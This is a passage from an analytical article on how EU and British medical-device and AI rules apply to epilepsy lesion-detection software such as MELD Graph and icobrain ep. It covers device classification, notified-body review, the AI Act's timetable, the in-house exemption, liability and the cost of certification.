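Published examples don't resolve this. RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR IVDR* quotes official guidance that puts a program for analysing images of suspected melanoma in class III. But *Interplay of Medical Devices and AI* (Doerge and Pérez Ruiz, 2025), a presentation from the notified body BSI, gives software that marks suspected bleeding in the skull on CT as an example of class IIa. Such bleeding can kill within hours, so it is hard to see why this software should be two classes lower. The MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification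 of Software* (2019), which member states' representatives endorsed and revised in June 2025, is not legally binding.

Icometrix's epilepsy product is in class IIa. The distributor Incepto's product page, *icobrain ep*, describes it as one of the reports from a larger device, icobrain mr, with SGS Belgium as the notified body. The page presents the bright FLAIR areas that the software measures next to the cortex as a possible sign of cortical dysplasia. Icometrix did not ask the FDA to clear that claim. Incepto also warns that doctors must not rely on icobrain mr alone. A distributor's page may claim more than the certificate covers, so a hospital should check the manual to see whether the certified purpose includes dysplasia.

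### What a notified body checks

The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines its technical documentation. For AI products, Doerge and Pérez Ruiz look for a clear description of the training and test data, tests for bias and robustness, cybersecurity measures and a plan for handling changes. BSI's AI specialists usually spend two days on a first review. Two days is probably enough to find missing or weak evidence, but not to repeat the company's tests.

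How much the notified body checks depends on the device's class. In class IIa, it has to examine the file of only one representative device in each category that the company makes. In class IIb, it samples from narrower groups. A class IIa certificate therefore doesn't prove that anyone outside the company examined the evidence for a particular report such as icobrain ep.

Doerge and Pérez Ruiz say that applicants often provide too little evidence that their AI works on data not used to develop it. A good assessor would raise this with the maker of an FCD detector, because specificity in published studies was much lower in external tests than in internal ones.

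In their haemorrhage example, the maker wants permission in advance to retrain the program and to change the design of its neural network. BSI, a notified body, says a new network design needs a new certificate. A retrained version with the same design must match the original on robustness, security and bias as well as accuracy. By that standard, the MELD team would have needed a new certificate when it replaced its per-vertex classifier with MELD Graph.

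### Clinical evidence and follow-up after sale

The maker also has to write a clinical evaluation, which weighs the favourable and unfavourable clinical data and justifies why they are sufficient for the intended purpose. EU guidance for software divides this into three parts. Applied to icobrain ep, they might look like this:

| What the maker has to show | Hippocampal asymmetry | Bright FLAIR areas near the cortex |
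|---|---|---|
| The measurement is linked to the disease | Strong link to HS | Weaker link to FCD, since many dysplasias aren't bright on FLAIR |
| The software measures it correctly | Comparison with hand-labelled volumes | Comparison with hand-drawn outlines |
| The result is useful in the intended patients | Test in people under assessment for epilepsy | The same, with lesions that tissue or SEEG has confirmed |

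The MDR's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis. A manufacturer can therefore get a certificate by showing that doctors diagnose more accurately with its software, without showing that more patients become seizure-free. New clinical investigations are normally required only for implants and class III devices, so manufacturers of lower-class devices can often rely on existing data.

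Buyers have little access to this evidence. The MDR requires companies to publish a summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. In the US, by contrast, icometrix's summaries are public. Incepto advertises icobrain ep with the words "Enhance sensitivity" but lists no publications, so a hospital would have to ask icometrix for the data.

Once a device is on sale, the company must keep collecting clinical data and act on what it finds. It must update its safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health. The notified body audits the company at least once a year, and certificates currently last no more than five years.

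Some older products are still on sale under the rules that preceded the MDR. According to the Council of the EU's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage*, makers have until the end of 2027 to certify higher-risk devices under the MDR and until the end of 2028 for the rest, if they meet certain conditions. A hospital should therefore ask which law a product's certificate was issued under.

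### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which in practice means class IIa and above. Many of its duties overlap with the MDR's, but three are more specific:

- **Data.** The training and test data must be relevant to the intended purpose and sufficiently representative of the patients. An FCD detector trained mostly on type II lesions would need more data on type I, or a narrower purpose.
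- **Human oversight.** The maker must design the system so that users can understand its limits and reject its output. The Act mentions automation bias by name. The hospital must give the job of oversight to people with suitable training.
- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, and the hospital must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A log of the software version and the images used would help trace faults such as MELD Graph's misplaced marks. But six months is too short for epilepsy surgery, where assessment alone can take years.

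The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. Guides written before then, including BSI's, give August 2027 as the start for medical devices. The dates now in force are:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | The Commission's guidelines on combining the Act with product laws such as the MDR are due |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission must specify which duties makers can skip because product law already gives equal protection |
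| Late January 2028 | Notified bodies for medical devices lose a temporary power to assess high-risk AI without separate designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for use by public authorities |

A product on sale before August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its maker significantly changes its design. The exception in the last row could matter a great deal for epilepsy because many surgical centres are state hospitals, but it isn't clear whether a state hospital counts as a public authority for this purpose.

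### Proposals to simplify both laws

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products listed there. The Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) include changes to the part of the MDR that contains Rule 11, so an FCD detector's class could change too.

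Doctors' and manufacturers' associations disagree about the move. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, asked for stable legislation and more guidance within the current framework. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, reports in *MedTech Monthly* (2026) that it had lobbied for medical technology to have its own AI rules. The July regulation moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices where they were. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the overlap to be settled mainly through the MDR revision (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026).

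That revision is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text. The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). On 8 December the member states' governments adopted their position in the Council, and Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

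TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that the governments' position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association represents German testing organisations, some of which are notified bodies and earn money from these checks. *MDR-Reform*, from the industry association Pharma Deutschland, complains that the same position still requires companies to renew certificates. A company planning an FCD detector now has to prepare for the existing rules while expecting them to change before it finishes.

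### Britain

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the EU laws that the MDR replaced. Rule 11 doesn't apply there, and some diagnostic software falls into class I, where makers certify themselves. For now, Britain also accepts devices with EU certification, so a company with an EU-certified FCD detector could sell it there after registering with the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In June 2025, it tightened makers' duties to monitor devices after sale and report incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR.

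The British rules on hospital-made software are less developed than the EU's. MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* explains that the 2002 regulations exempt laboratory tests that a health institution makes and uses on its own premises or close by. It says they contain no such exemption for other medical devices, including software. A hospital that writes its own software can argue that it never placed the software on the market, since nobody else received it. That argument hardly applies to a program as widely shared as MELD Graph. Even Great Ormond Street Hospital, whose doctors worked with the developers, is legally separate from the universities involved.

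### When using research software counts as research

The MELD Project describes MELD Graph's use in more than 100 hospitals as research. But the same program can be part of a study one day and part of a patient's care the next. The legal position depends on why the hospital runs it and who acts on the result:

| What the hospital does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Runs it on stored scans for a study and gives no results to the patients' doctors | Research, under ethics and data-protection rules |
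| Shows the results to the surgical team under an approved protocol, with consent, as in the London SEEG study | Research that tests a device on patients, which needs stricter approval |
| Runs it on one difficult case and discusses the marks at the surgical conference | Patient care |
| Runs it for a study, notices a convincing mark and tells the patient's neurologist | Starts as research and becomes care, with no clear dividing line |

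Several of the cases in Ripart's talk seem to fit the third row, unless a study protocol covered them. In the Bristol case, for example, the doctors' purpose was to treat the child.

The AI Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, so it would not exempt a program that a hospital also uses for care. Its exemption for open-source software doesn't cover high-risk systems, including medical devices classed as high-risk.

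The developers' legal position is also debatable. The MDR covers software supplied free of charge only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A university team that gives its program away and warns against clinical use has a good case that it isn't selling a medical device. Its case would be weaker if it charged for support or promoted the program as a way to diagnose patients.

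### The exemption for devices made in-house

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a hospital make and use its own device without a notified body. The hospital must meet every condition, and some are difficult with MELD Graph:

| Condition | With MELD Graph |
|---|---|
| The hospital makes the device, and only health institutions use it | The MELD team wrote the program |
| The hospital doesn't transfer it to another legal entity | The hospital could not pass its adapted version to a partner hospital |
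| A quality management system covers manufacture and use | Someone has to control versions, installation and training |
| No equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs as well | Easy to argue while no certified FCD detector exists |
| The hospital documents the design and performance | It needs evidence about code that other people wrote |
| The hospital publishes a declaration that the device meets the MDR's basic safety requirements, or explains where it doesn't | It has to take public responsibility for the program |
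| The hospital reviews its clinical experience and corrects problems | It has to track marks, operations and results |

The exemption also doesn't cover manufacture on an industrial scale. National authorities can inspect the hospital, ask for its justification and restrict particular types of device.

The hardest question is whether the hospital has made anything. Under draft guidance published by EAHP (2024), the European hospital pharmacists' association, combining products or significantly modifying them counts as manufacture. A hospital that built MELD Graph into an automated system, as Freiburg did with MAP18, would have a reasonable claim to have made something, while one that installed the program unchanged would have a much weaker claim. This is odd because the hospital that changes the software least probably adds the least risk.

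The condition about equivalent products could also end the exemption for all hospitals. Today a hospital can argue that icobrain ep isn't equivalent, since it measures bright areas and doesn't look for thick or blurred cortex. If a company certified a true FCD detector, each hospital would have to show that the free program served its patients better. In theory, outperforming a mediocre certified product would be easy, but few hospitals have enough patients with confirmed lesions to prove it.

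An in-house device is probably also exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, because those depend on an assessment by a notified body. If so, a hospital that runs its own version would face fewer AI rules than one that buys a certified product. The hospital with the in-house version would still have to support its staff's understanding of AI, as the Act requires of any organisation that uses AI in its work.

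The MDR revision may loosen the ban on transfers. LabMed, a British laboratory medicine association, reproduces wording that would let one health institution pass a laboratory test to another if both can trace it. The receiving institution would have to report any incident to the one that supplied the test. A similar rule for software would suit epilepsy well, because a large centre could maintain one version and smaller centres could report faults to it.

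### Who answers for a harmful result

If a team places an electrode at a false mark made by research software and the patient has a bleed, the patient's claim would normally be against the hospital, or in some countries the doctors, under national negligence law. The main question would be whether a competent team could reasonably have placed that electrode, given the EEG, the scan and everything else it knew. Using uncertified software would not automatically make the decision negligent, but the hospital would have to explain why it trusted the result. A written record of what the radiologist saw before viewing the software's marks would help.

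Suing over a missed lesion is harder, because the patient would have to show that a competent reader would have found it and that an earlier operation would probably have helped. If the radiologist stopped looking because the software had marked nothing, blaming the software would be a poor defence, since its developers warn users not to rely on it for care.

Under MELD Graph's terms, hospitals that use it clinically do so entirely at their own risk. Patients never agreed to those terms and might still sue the developers. It is unsettled whether an academic team owes a duty of care to a patient at a hospital that ignored the team's warning, though the warning would probably help the team's defence.

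New EU product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and make it easier for injured people to prove a defect in complex technology. But they exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they would probably not help a patient harmed by MELD Graph. If a company built the same code into a product, the company would be liable for defects in that code. In Britain, it is still unclear whether software on its own counts as a product under the 1987 law on defective products.

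A hospital that buys a certified product keeps its own responsibility, but the patient can also claim against the company. The MDR requires the company to have enough financial cover for its potential liability.

### Protection against cost

Maintenance is the strongest argument for certification. A certified maker would have to investigate faults like those in MELD Graph, report serious incidents and contact its customers. The MELD team could not handle annual audits, write regular safety reports and meet 15-day reporting deadlines in its one day a week.

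There is fairly good evidence that the EU rules cost too much, but little of it concerns epilepsy. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (2026), an evaluation of the EU framework found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025) reports that the Commission expects its revision to save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administration. In *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), MedTech Europe complains of slow and unpredictable assessments. Its members would save money under the revision, but the evaluation supports much of the complaint. In May 2026 the Commission also adopted a separate regulation to make assessments more predictable.

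There seems to be no public figure for the cost of certifying an FCD detector. An invented example shows what would matter. Suppose certification costs €500,000 and keeping the certificate costs €150,000 a year for five years. If $h$ hospitals each use the software on 20 patients a year, the cost per patient is

$$\frac{500{,}000+5\times150{,}000}{5\times20\times h}=\frac{12{,}500}{h}\ \text{euros}$$

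That is €125 with 100 hospitals, a small sum beside the cost of a surgical assessment, but €1,250 with ten, which is harder to justify without evidence of benefit. These figures leave out any new clinical study, which could easily cost more than the certificate. Someone also has to pay the first €500,000 before any hospital has bought the product, and research grants often don't cover that kind of work.

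Under EU guidance from 2024, makers can sometimes put "orphan" devices on sale with limited clinical data and collect more afterwards. These devices are meant for conditions that appear in no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU. An FCD detector might qualify if the count covers only people with FCD, but would be less likely to if it covers everyone hospitals would run the detector on, namely people with a suspicious history and a normal scan.

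The cost of certification has kept these tools out of hospitals that insist on a certificate. Some other hospitals already use them uncertified, which leaves their patients without a manufacturer that must track faults. Certification seems worth paying for if the software is to spread beyond specialist centres, because a general hospital is less able to check the output or notice a bad update. Public funders or a group of hospitals could pay a company or a non-profit to act as manufacturer, which would keep the price from depending on a few early buyers.

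Banning the research versions until then would also deprive some patients of a second look that an expert could check. A specialist centre that wants to keep using MELD Graph would do well to meet the in-house conditions as far as it can, even if it isn't sure they apply. The written justification, version control and review of results would protect patients under any reading of the law.
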